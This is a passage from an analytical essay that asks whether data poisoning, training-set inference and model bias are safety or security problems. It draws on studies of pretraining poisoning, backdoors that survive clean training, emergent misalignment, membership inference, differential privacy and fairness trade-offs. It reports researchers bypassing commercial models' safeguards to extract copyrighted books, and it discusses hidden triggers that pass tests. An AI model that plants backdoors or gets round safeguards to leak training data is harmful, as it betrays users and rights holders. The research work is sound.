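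Researchers investigated both gaps in 2026. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that an outsider tries to plant on ordinary web pages would end up in a training set. They multiplied the chances that a page accepts the text, that an automatic collector captures it and that the developer's filters keep it, and got about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Trying that many pages would be a lot of work for one person but not for a program, so Anthropic's point about access reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

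They also planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, then trained the models further on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model about 11 times as large kept less than 15%. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful hidden behaviour planted in pretraining could survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that it was stronger in the larger models.

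These results may be compatible. A general preference for one company affects many ordinary answers, which later training on clean examples may change, but that training may never affect the response to a specific trigger. The studies also differ in training methods, and their models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it would be rash to extend either trend to those.

### A breach that hurts nobody

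By Qi and colleagues' reasoning about jailbreaks, it was a security failure when a research model printed gibberish, even though nobody was injured and one could reasonably say that nothing unsafe happened.

Whether the attack is also a safety problem depends partly on where the model is used. If a hospital uses it to summarise patients' records, a trigger in one record could make it produce gibberish when a doctor urgently needs a summary. Gibberish is still one of the less dangerous failures, because the doctor will notice it at once and read the record herself. A fluent summary that left out an allergy would be much worse, because she might not notice the omission.

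The study is easier to classify than the event. It counts as AI safety under the harm definition because the researchers aimed to prevent harm, planting a harmless trigger to learn how to stop harmful ones. A safety engineer would reach a similar conclusion by treating the method as a hazard. Even though the trigger hurt no one, the engineer would want to know whether other models have the same vulnerability.

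The comparison works only if the harmless case is a guide to the harmful one. This was fairly uncertain in October 2025, when Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant faulty code or get round a model's restrictions than to make it produce gibberish. The results of Hu and colleagues strengthen the inference, but they don't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant harmful behaviour in a large commercial model.

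### Artists, pranksters and narrow data

Sometimes the person who alters the data has the right to do so. Artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their own images before publishing them, to deter developers from training on them. The artist wants any model trained on the images to go wrong, so a strict test by intent would classify her as an attacker and the case as a security problem.

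But security specialists usually define a loss of integrity as an *unauthorised* change. The artist is authorised to change her own picture, and she may say that the developer acted without permission. If she never offered the picture as training data, it is hard to see which of the developer's rights she violated by altering it. Still, if her picture causes harm to a model's users, they have the same complaint as the victims of any other poisoning.

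The harm definition covers harm from developing AI systems as well as from using them. If training on artists' work without permission harms them, building a tool that deters it could count as AI safety research. Building a tool that removes the alterations could also count, if the aim were to protect the model's users. The definition therefore does not help anyone choose between the two sides of the dispute.

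Pranksters, such as those who made Microsoft's chatbot Tay misbehave, are also difficult because users with different motives can cause the same problem. Suppose a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations, and 200 users teach it an insult. Some hate the insult's targets, some are bored, and a few are quoting the insult to complain about it. All have permission to type what they like, and each copy of the insult has much the same effect on the weights. The company could sort the users by motive to decide whom to ban, but not to decide which examples to remove. It could deal with all the examples by checking conversations before training on them.

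In other cases there is no attacker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of examples and the model then behaves badly on a wide range of other questions. The bad behaviour appears much more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found none that clearly reduced the wider problem while fitting the narrow examples equally well. They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and the test questions. This suggests that the narrow lesson and the broad misbehaviour are at least partly the same change in the model.

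A developer could cause this by accident, and an attacker who understood it could presumably supply the same examples on purpose. The accidental case resembles the broken sensor, but provenance checks would help even less, because the developer may know exactly where every example came from and have chosen each one herself. She would need to test the model on questions unrelated to the fine-tuning. Researchers who studied harmful training data only as an attack would have little reason to develop such tests.

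### Is poisoning simply security?

The four definitions give different verdicts on these cases:

| Case | Harm definition | Catastrophe definition | Engineering definition | Accident definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forged water readings** | Safety | Not safety, because the damage is local | A hazard for Khlaaf, a security event for Habli | Security |
| **Broken sensor** | Safety | Not safety, for the same reason | Safety | Safety |
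| **Gibberish trigger** | Safety, if the research aims to prevent later harm | Safety only if it helps to protect far more powerful systems | A hazard if people depend on the model | Security |
| **Nightshade** | Depends on whom the work protects | Not safety | Depends on whose losses count as harm | Security, if the artist is an attacker |
| **Narrow fine-tuning data** | Safety | Safety if powerful systems could go wrong in the same way | Safety if the behaviour could hurt someone | Safety |

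People who fear AI catastrophe have a particular reason to care about hidden triggers, because one of their worries is a powerful system that behaves well in tests and badly later. A model with a hidden trigger does roughly this, although a person planted the behaviour and the model need not have goals of its own. Researchers can therefore use such models to check whether their tests would detect hidden misbehaviour.

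The best argument for calling poisoning simply a security problem is that an attacker compromises the integrity of the training data, and the useful defences assume an opponent who adapts. Both points apply to the forged readings. Hu and colleagues also recommend that developers treat the origin of pretraining data as part of a system's security.

The strongest reply to treating data poisoning as only a security problem is that this describes the cause and leaves out the consequences. Tampering with training data is a security failure, but it can lead to a safety failure if the trained model then behaves dangerously. Data poisoning is therefore still relevant to people who work on safety, just as arson is relevant to people who design fire escapes.

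The reply could also affect which safeguards the waterworks adopts. It could add a fixed alarm at 25, a level that doctors have chosen and that training data cannot change. Water at 30 would set off the alarm even if a forger, a loose wire or a careless clerk had made the average wrong. Security staff might never think of this, because it neither keeps the forger out nor restores the data. Safety engineers would think of it only if they were willing to ask what happens when the readings are false, whatever the cause.

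Counting data poisoning as a safety problem does not make every attack one, though a critic could object that most attacks eventually hurt somebody. A rival who steals a developer's system prompt has broken confidentiality, but it is doubtful whether he has made anything unsafe on the traditional list of harms. Safety engineers should not handle poisoning alone, since they may assume that deliberate tampering will behave like an accidental fault. For the face-recognition door, security specialists are the right people to find out who tampered with the pictures and how. Someone still has to decide whether a face should be enough to open the door or whether visitors should also need a badge.

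## Training-set inference

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit particular examples, so the finished model usually does slightly better on those examples than on similar ones outside the training data. Anyone who can measure the difference can use it to guess what the developers trained on.

### Members and non-members

Researchers call a record in the training data a *member*. In the hospital case, an outsider has his neighbour's record and wants to know whether it is a member. He enters it into the model, checks how confidently the model predicts the neighbour's actual response to the drug, and guesses "member" if the confidence is above some threshold.

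The true positive rate (TPR) of such an attack is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that he wrongly flags. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's *advantage* as the difference:

advantage = TPR − FPR.

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Suppose the hospital's model makes the right prediction for 95% of the patients in its training data and 75% of other patients. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is right has a TPR of 0.95, an FPR of 0.75 and an advantage of 0.2. The gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and on other patients is called *overfitting*, and here it equals the attacker's advantage.

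An attack can have a large advantage even when many of its positive results are wrong. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes an attack on shopping records that had an advantage of nearly 0.5, but only about 67% of its positive results were right. If members and non-members were equally common, these figures fit an attack that flags every member and half of the non-members. If only one person in 100 were a member, about 2% of that attack's positive results would be right. Many researchers therefore now report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%.

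### The limit from differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a property of a training procedure that limits how much any single record can affect the resulting model. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy.

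To see what this does to an attacker, consider the set of all models that would make him say "member" about the neighbour. If the neighbour's record was not in the data, the chance of getting such a model is the FPR. If it was, the chance is the TPR. It follows that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit to compare the guarantee with what real attacks achieve. For ε = 1, δ close to 0 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR cannot exceed 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attacker who wrongly flags ten non-members can expect to correctly flag at most 27 members. This holds for every possible attack, including future ones. But the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. For ε = 5 and the same FPR, the formula gives a limit of 148%, which doesn't constrain the attacker because the TPR can never exceed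 100%.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. When Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on shopping records with ε = 1, it reached 14% of the accuracy of ordinary training. With ε = 10 it reached 71%. The attack they tried on the ε = 10 model found 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, barely better than guessing, although the formula allows for an attack that finds all of them. A model with a weak guarantee may therefore leak very little, but its developer can't promise that a better attack won't find more.

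### From shopping records to language models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues attacked models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. An attacker can't see such a model's training data, so they built *shadow models* that imitated it, using data they chose themselves. Because they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, they could train another model to recognise how a shadow model's answers differed between those records and others. They then applied this last model to the real target's answers.

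For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. It was over 70% accurate for a model trained on records of hospital stays in Texas. Overfitting explains much of this. The Google shopping model classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones, so labeling every correctly classified record as a training record would have given an advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) of about 0.34.

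Large language models are harder targets. Their developers train them on huge amounts of text and usually go through most of it only about once. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. It measured success by the *AUC*, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No attack exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. One reason is that non-members often share wording with members. In Wikipedia text outside the training data, about a third of all seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

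Earlier researchers had reported much better results by comparing, for example, Wikipedia articles written before 2017 with articles written after the start of 2023. But *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, could identify 94.7% of the members in that comparison at a false positive rate of 5%, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones. To avoid this mistake, Wang and colleagues took a model partway through training and compared text it had already processed with text it had not yet reached. The developers had shuffled all of this text together before training. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six attacks they tried was clearly better than chance.

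These attacks used fairly little compute, which left open whether a determined attacker could do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to find out. For each record, their attack checks whether the target model responds more like models trained with that record or models trained without it. The attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way and was only 0.553 for the largest, which had about a billion parameters. It rose to 0.797 for a smaller model trained for ten passes over its data.

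Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and their order. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, inserting one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for subject and difficulty. The institute's own version of the model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the control.

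The main attack found only 3.8% of the documents that the model had processed once, at an FPR of 1%, even though it had a better comparison than any real attacker would have. Variants that adjusted for the kind of document and the difficulty of individual words found up to 31.4%. The attack began to find most scientific papers when they appeared between four and eight times. Even 3.8% is more than the 2.7% allowed by a strict guarantee, differential privacy with ε = 1 for each document.

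Testing a whole collection is much easier than testing one document, because random differences between documents tend to cancel out while the effect of training does not. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An investigator without the near-perfect comparison model could train a similar one and would then need 14 pairs. With only the published version from before the last stage of training, she would need 87.

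### Getting the text itself

*Extraction* means getting a model to output its training data. Unlike a membership test, which requires already having the record, extraction may need only the opening words of a text. If a model continues a novel word for word for several pages, the developers almost certainly trained it on that text, so successful extraction is also evidence of membership.

An attack can show that a model was trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack flagged most confidently for one model, of which 713 were members of the training set. They estimated that extracting even the easiest of these members would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

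*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue exactly, and kept asking for more. Two of the models complied directly, and the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order.

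The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in their most successful run with each model.

| Model | Share of the book | Needed to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The run with Claude cost about $120 and the one with Gemini about $2.40. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue it.

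These numbers are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that safeguards on a commercial product did not reliably stop it from outputting memorised text, although developers have since released newer models.

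### How large is the risk?

The risk from membership inference now looks small for a single document that a large language model was trained on once. An attacker would need a good comparison model and would still either miss most training documents or accept many false alarms. Extraction is a serious risk for text the model has memorised, which is probably mainly text that appears many times in the training data, so a famous novel is more exposed than a letter on one obscure web page.

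The hospital should worry more than these results suggest. Its model may have been trained repeatedly on the records of a few thousand patients, which makes it more like the models that Shokri and colleagues attacked than like a general-purpose language model. The same may apply to a language model that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own notes.

Still, someone who has a neighbour's complete medical record probably knows the diagnosis already. The attack is most useful to someone whose information doesn't mention the disease. For example, he might find the neighbour's genetic profile on a genealogy website and test it against a model that researchers built from the genes of people with a certain condition. Learning that the profile was in the training data would tell him that the neighbour has the condition, which is damaging information he didn't already have.

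### Trying the three labels

The leak does not seem to be a reliability problem if the hospital's model predicts responses to the drug as accurately as its specification requires. It is more like one when overfitting causes the leak, because a model that does much worse on new patients than on those in its training data may well fail to meet its specification. Reducing the overfitting would then improve both accuracy and privacy.

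But Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is not necessary for membership inference. They describe a sabotaged training procedure whose models perform almost as well on new data as on their training data, yet anyone who knows the trick can tell from the models' answers exactly who was in the training data. Models can also leak without sabotage. Hayes and colleagues' attack did better than chance on models that were trained on their data only once and so had little opportunity to overfit. A hospital that tested only for accuracy could miss such a leak.

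Security is a more natural label, since the hospital has lost confidentiality, and Qi and colleagues also count extraction as a threat to confidentiality. But the usual security measures may not help much, because the outsider can stay within the access the hospital gave him. The hospital authorised him to receive predictions without realising that they contained a second message.

The direction of harm doesn't settle whether this leak is a security or a safety problem, just as it doesn't for an accidental leak, because the system loses information but a patient outside it suffers. The same is true when a burglar steals files from a doctor's office. Most people would call that a security failure because they think first about how the burglar got in, and would mention safety only if the files put somebody in danger. It is worth asking both how the information got out and how it could harm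 the patient, since answering one question doesn't answer the other.

### A blackmailer, an author and a regulator

People can use the same training-set inference technique for very different purposes. A blackmailer might use it to try to find out whether a politician is in a disease register, a novelist to try to find out whether a developer trained on her books, and a regulator to check what a developer says about its training data.

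The blackmailer is an attacker by any of the usual definitions, and he is dangerous even when his test is wrong. If he falsely concludes that the politician has the disease and publishes this, she may lose her job, even though she was never in the register and no confidential record about her has leaked. Protecting the training data would not be enough to protect her. It would also help if the public knew how often these tests fail.

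The novelist reveals something the developer may want to keep secret, so in a narrow technical sense she breaches confidentiality too. But it is odd to call her an attacker for finding out what someone else did with her own work. Her project could even count as AI safety research under the harm definition, as could the work of the artists who use Nightshade.

She will have trouble proving her case statistically. To use Banaei and colleagues' method, she would need a dozen or more works that the developer may have used, and similar ones it could not have used, such as unpublished stories from the same years. If she compared her old novels with her latest one instead, any difference might only reflect a change in her style. She would also need the probability the model assigns to each word, which a commercial product may not show.

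Extracting the book would give her more convincing evidence, but failing to extract it would not show that the developer had left it out of the training data. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American cases in which judges found that training on copyrighted books can be lawful. The judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. A German court has ruled that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that ruling was under appeal in early 2026.

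The regulator may simply be able to demand the list of training data, in which case a membership test is useful mainly for checking that the list is honest. Since the law authorises the regulator to look, the test breaches nobody's confidentiality. A regulator can also use attacks to check a claim about differential privacy. Erlingsson and colleagues show that if an attack has advantage γ, the model's ε must be at least

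ln((1 − δ) / (1 − γ)).

Suppose a developer claims ε = 0.1 with δ close to 0, and the regulator's attack has an advantage of 0.2. If the regulator has tested enough records to rule out luck, ε must be at least ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, so the claim is false.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Duan and colleagues found that changing only a few words of a training text made existing attacks classify it as not part of the training set, often with high confidence. A model could therefore pass the regulator's test and still reveal the content of somebody's letter in slightly different words.

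So it makes little sense to classify the technique itself as safety or security. Developers who want to stop the blackmailer will also make the novelist's and the regulator's work harder, because noise that hides whether a patient's record was in the training set also hides whether a book was. Developers could give the regulator special access, but the novelist would need a court to order the developer to open its records.

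### Is losing privacy a harm?

Engineers traditionally count damage to health, property and the environment as harm. Loss of privacy is not on that list, but it can lead to harms that are. A patient whose illness becomes known may be attacked by a relative, lose her income or suffer a mental breakdown. A safety engineer could therefore treat the leak of private information as a hazard without deciding whether it is a harm in itself. Engineers already treat a gas leak as a hazard before it causes an explosion.

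This applies well to the disease register and poorly to trivial leaks, which seems right. Few people would be harmed if a stranger learned that a shop had used their grocery purchases to train a model. Varshney's threshold, which counts any sufficiently severe outcome as a harm, gives a similar result.

Neither approach covers a leak with no consequences. If the outsider learns that his neighbour has the disease but tells nobody and never acts on it, the neighbour's health, income and reputation are unchanged. Many people would still say that the outsider has wronged him. Someone who agrees can either count the loss of privacy as a harm or call it a different kind of wrong, which safety engineering was never meant to measure.

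There are practical reasons to treat privacy as a separate category. Shokri and colleagues point out that a useful model can expose people who were never in its training data. If researchers discover that a visible trait often goes with a genetic disease, anyone can guess that a stranger with the trait may have the disease, even though no record has leaked. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what a model reveals about any one person's participation, and leaving one person out of the study would hardly change the result. Protecting the stranger may require rules about how employers and insurers can use such guesses, which security teams and safety engineers can't provide by changing the model.

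Privacy also depends on permission, which physical injury usually doesn't. A fact about a patient can properly go to her doctor but not to her employer. A privacy specialist asks who may know what and on which terms, a question that an engineer who counts injuries could easily skip.

The main argument against a separate category is that people may use it to leave the problem to someone else. If the safety team thinks that leaks belong to the privacy team, and the privacy team only checks whether patients signed a consent form, perhaps nobody will test the finished model. Qi and colleagues suggest a way round this. They describe privacy as one of several areas that have their own specialists and kinds of harm, but that people may still need to deal with to make a system safe. Safety engineers could then list leaks as a hazard and ask privacy specialists how to measure and prevent them.

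Separating privacy from injuries is particularly useful when the two conflict. Suppose the hospital adds enough noise to hide whether each patient was in the training set, and the model then recommends the wrong drug for 50 more patients in every 10,000. The hospital may have good reasons to accept or refuse this tradeoff. But if it combined privacy and injuries into a single "safety" score, the score might go up while more patients got the wrong drug.

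## Model bias

Some model biases are ordinary defects that engineers can find and repair. Others come from what the developers asked the model to do, or from a conflict between kinds of equality that an imperfect model can't satisfy all at once.

### Wrong estimates, unequal errors and stereotypes

Suppose the bank's model overestimates every applicant's chance of defaulting on a loan by five percentage points. This is statistical bias, but it affects everyone alike, and the bank can correct it by comparing the predictions with actual defaults. Now suppose the estimates are five points too high for women and five points too low for men, and half the applicants are women. The average error is zero, so the model has no overall statistical bias, but women pay more for their loans than they should and men pay less.

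A model can also make more mistakes about one group than about another. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the well-known *Gender Shades* audit of 2018, in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women, partly because of unbalanced training data. After the audit measured the errors separately for each group, the companies updated their programs and substantially reduced the gap.

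How a model portrays people is harder to judge as right or wrong. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* measures gender and skin-tone bias in two recent image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. If someone asks a generator for a picture of a nurse and gets a woman, nothing is wrong with that picture. Any bias shows up only over many requests, and even then people may disagree about the right result. If nine nurses in ten are women, a generator that draws women nine times in ten matches the workforce, while one that draws equal numbers of men and women avoids suggesting that the job is not for men. Someone has to choose a target before engineers can call either result a failure.

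### Equalities that conflict

Some American courts use computer-generated scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that one of these scores, COMPAS, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same for both races, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

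Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that these claims are compatible. If a high-risk score means the same for two groups that reoffend at different rates, their error rates will generally differ. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

For a bank that wants to flag applicants who would default, the symbols mean the following:

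- p, the *base rate*, is the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of the people the model flags who really would default.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 younger applicants, half of whom would default, and 1,000 older ones, a fifth of whom would. In both groups the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.7 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.3.

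| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, and the model flags them | 350 | 140 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A younger person who would repay is four times as likely as an older one to be wrongly denied a loan, even though the model's flags are correct equally often in both groups (equal PPV) and it catches the same share of defaulters in each. There are more defaulters among the young, so the model flags more young people. The same share of flags is wrong in each group, so more young people are wrongly flagged, out of a smaller number who would repay.

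The bank could equalise the false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To lower the rate for younger applicants to 7.5% and keep a PPV of 0.7, it would have to flag so few of them that it missed 82.5% of the defaulters among them instead of 30%. Alternatively, it could raise the rate for older applicants to 30%, which would not help any younger applicant. It would then refuse 240 older people who would have repaid, instead of 60, and only about 37% of the older people it flagged would default.

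A perfect model would avoid the conflict, because it would never flag anyone who would repay. Better predictions can therefore reduce the conflict. But as long as the model makes mistakes and the base rates differ, somebody has to choose between equal false positive rates and flags that indicate the same risk of default in every group. Reliability engineers can calculate the consequences of each choice, but that calculation doesn't determine which kind of equality the bank should value more.

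In the 6,150 Florida cases that Chouldechova studied, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping the same positive predictive value (PPV) for both groups, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ between groups.

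The base rates may be misleading, because the records show only the reoffenders whom the police caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch members of one group more often, the recorded rates partly measure policing. She calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and a score that satisfies a chosen equality on these records could still treat people unfairly.

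### A model that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if the software's risk score put them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input.

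The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for both races. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, mistrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes may contribute to this gap. Because the score was based on predicted cost, a Black patient generally had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

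To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically select rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital that changed its software should expect a smaller shift than the simulation produced. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, and no software has that data in advance. It also added only Black patients, although some sick White patients below the cutoff presumably deserved places too. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, Black patients made up 26.7% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted chronic conditions, still nearly twice the 14.1% under one that predicted costs.

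If the specification was to predict costs, the software met it and still did harm, as the computer in the English chemical reactor did. If its intended function was to find the patients who most needed help, Avižienis and colleagues would say that it failed and the fault lay in the specification. In either case, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

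The developers had sensible reasons to predict costs. Insurance records include costs, sicker patients usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Nobody seems to have intended the bias, so this case fits the accident definition of AI safety well.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original software, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new version cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

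Developers might be able to catch such mistakes before a model goes into use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method for identifying the least distorted quantity to predict, using records from only 1,024 patients in this case. But the options were total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, so the method could identify illness as the better target only because someone had thought to include a measure of it.

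### When bias can injure people

A pulse oximeter, which need not involve any AI, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. It can read too high on darker skin. Suppose a hospital gives patients extra oxygen when the reading falls below 90%. A patient whose true level is 87% but whose reading is 91% will not get it and may be seriously harmed. The device's bias is therefore unsafe in the traditional sense, as well as unfair.

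Pedestrian detectors, which driverless cars use to find people in camera images, raise the same problem for AI. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) examined them because unequal detection could lead to unequal numbers of crashes, and found that they performed clearly worse on children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images in which people had labelled the pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults.

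One of the most accurate detectors missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children. It missed far fewer children than the average detector did, but the ratio of its child miss rate to its adult miss rate was larger. Across all images, average miss rates differed little by gender or skin tone, but at night the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on separate images, so these figures are not crash rates. A moving car takes many pictures of the same person and may have other sensors. The study also had only 591 labelled children, compared with 19,524 adults. Still, the gap appears in every dataset and for every detector, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

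Children are probably missed more often because they are small and take up fewer pixels, so an engineer can work on detecting small figures without looking for prejudice in the training data. But she might not notice the problem unless she compared the miss rates for children and adults. Children are so rare in these images that the overall miss rate is about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults alone.

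The engineer is trying to reduce the number of people hit, and she compares the detector's miss rates across groups to decide where to start. She would not equalize the rates by making the detector miss another 20 adults in every 100, because more people would be hit. Every definition of AI safety except the catastrophe definition covers this work without requiring a theory of fairness.

### Harm and justice

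The simplest argument for calling other kinds of bias safety problems is that losing a job or loan can damage a life as badly as an injury. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond take roughly this view in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*. They sort AI harms by whether they fall on individuals, groups or society, and count discrimination as harm to groups. They point out that discrimination usually comes from biased data, so even a well-coded system can discriminate. But they count car crashes as harm to individuals, because they say crashes don't systematically affect particular groups. Detectors that miss children show that the categories overlap, since they put a particular group at greater risk of being hit.

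Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from the training text. That is a good reason for people who study the two problems to talk to each other, but the problems may need different remedies. A developer can delete a web page that explains how to build a bomb, but it is hard to delete a stereotype that she could find only by comparing millions of pages, each of them harmless. The argument also hardly applies to the bank, because its lending records contain neither insults nor bomb-making instructions.

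Shared methods may be a better reason to connect the fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention that, on some views, whether a model discriminates depends partly on how it reaches its decisions. For instance, two models might reject the same applicants, one because of their debts and the other because it infers their race from their address. A test of outputs alone could not tell these models apart, and it might also miss a model that deceives its developers. Research on how models work internally could help with both discrimination and deception.

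The main argument against counting model bias as AI safety is that discrimination can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. Suppose a company's hiring model marks down women and rejects an applicant who would otherwise have got the job. She takes a better job elsewhere, and the company collapses a month later. The rejection left her better off, but the company still wronged her.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, says that an applicant whom a company's AI system rejects for reasons tied to race or gender is "unquestionably harmed", because the public agrees that nobody should be victimised for such characteristics. That reason shows that the company wronged her, but whether it also harmed her depends on whether unfair treatment is itself a harm. If it is, the harm definition covers all discrimination, but it also covers much of what people usually call justice.

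The bank example suggests that it is useful to distinguish the two ideas. The bank could equalise its false positive rates by refusing 180 more older people who would have repaid, but this would do more harm. Someone who cares only about harm would reject this at once, while someone who cares about equal treatment would probably reject it too but would give up something they value.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede that debates over whether fairness can be measured bear on whether fairness research "could ever be seen through the lens of harm reduction". Chouldechova's result strengthens this concession, because it shows that choosing what to measure is part of the dispute. Engineers can treat the remaining gap as a harm to reduce only after people have agreed on which equality matters and why departures from it hurt someone. The argument that produces this agreement is not itself harm reduction.

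Discrimination also has its own laws and specialists, and an engineer without legal training could easily choose the wrong test for it. Li and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule in American anti-discrimination law, which compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups. If a model shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the required 80%. Equalising the model's error rates would not necessarily fix this, because the rule doesn't take into account who should have been selected. Chouldechova thinks that comparing selection rates makes sense in hiring but is hard to justify when predicting crime.

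The fact that model bias has its own laws and specialists is a weak reason to exclude it from AI safety. Food poisoning has them too, and people still consider it a safety problem.

Some people who worry about discrimination don't want the safety label either. Deepak P. fears that governments and companies will use "safety" to mean protection against visible mishaps, and that a company could then call a discriminatory insurance model safe. A rejected applicant often can't prove discrimination, because she doesn't know why the model rejected her. He would like developers to disclose their code and data, the objectives they give their models and the reasons for individual decisions. Disclosing the objective would have been especially useful in the hospital case, because the whole problem was the decision to predict costs. His fear about the word has some basis in Britain, where the government's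 AI Security Institute leaves bias out of its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, also objects to a shared name.

### Does the deployment decide?

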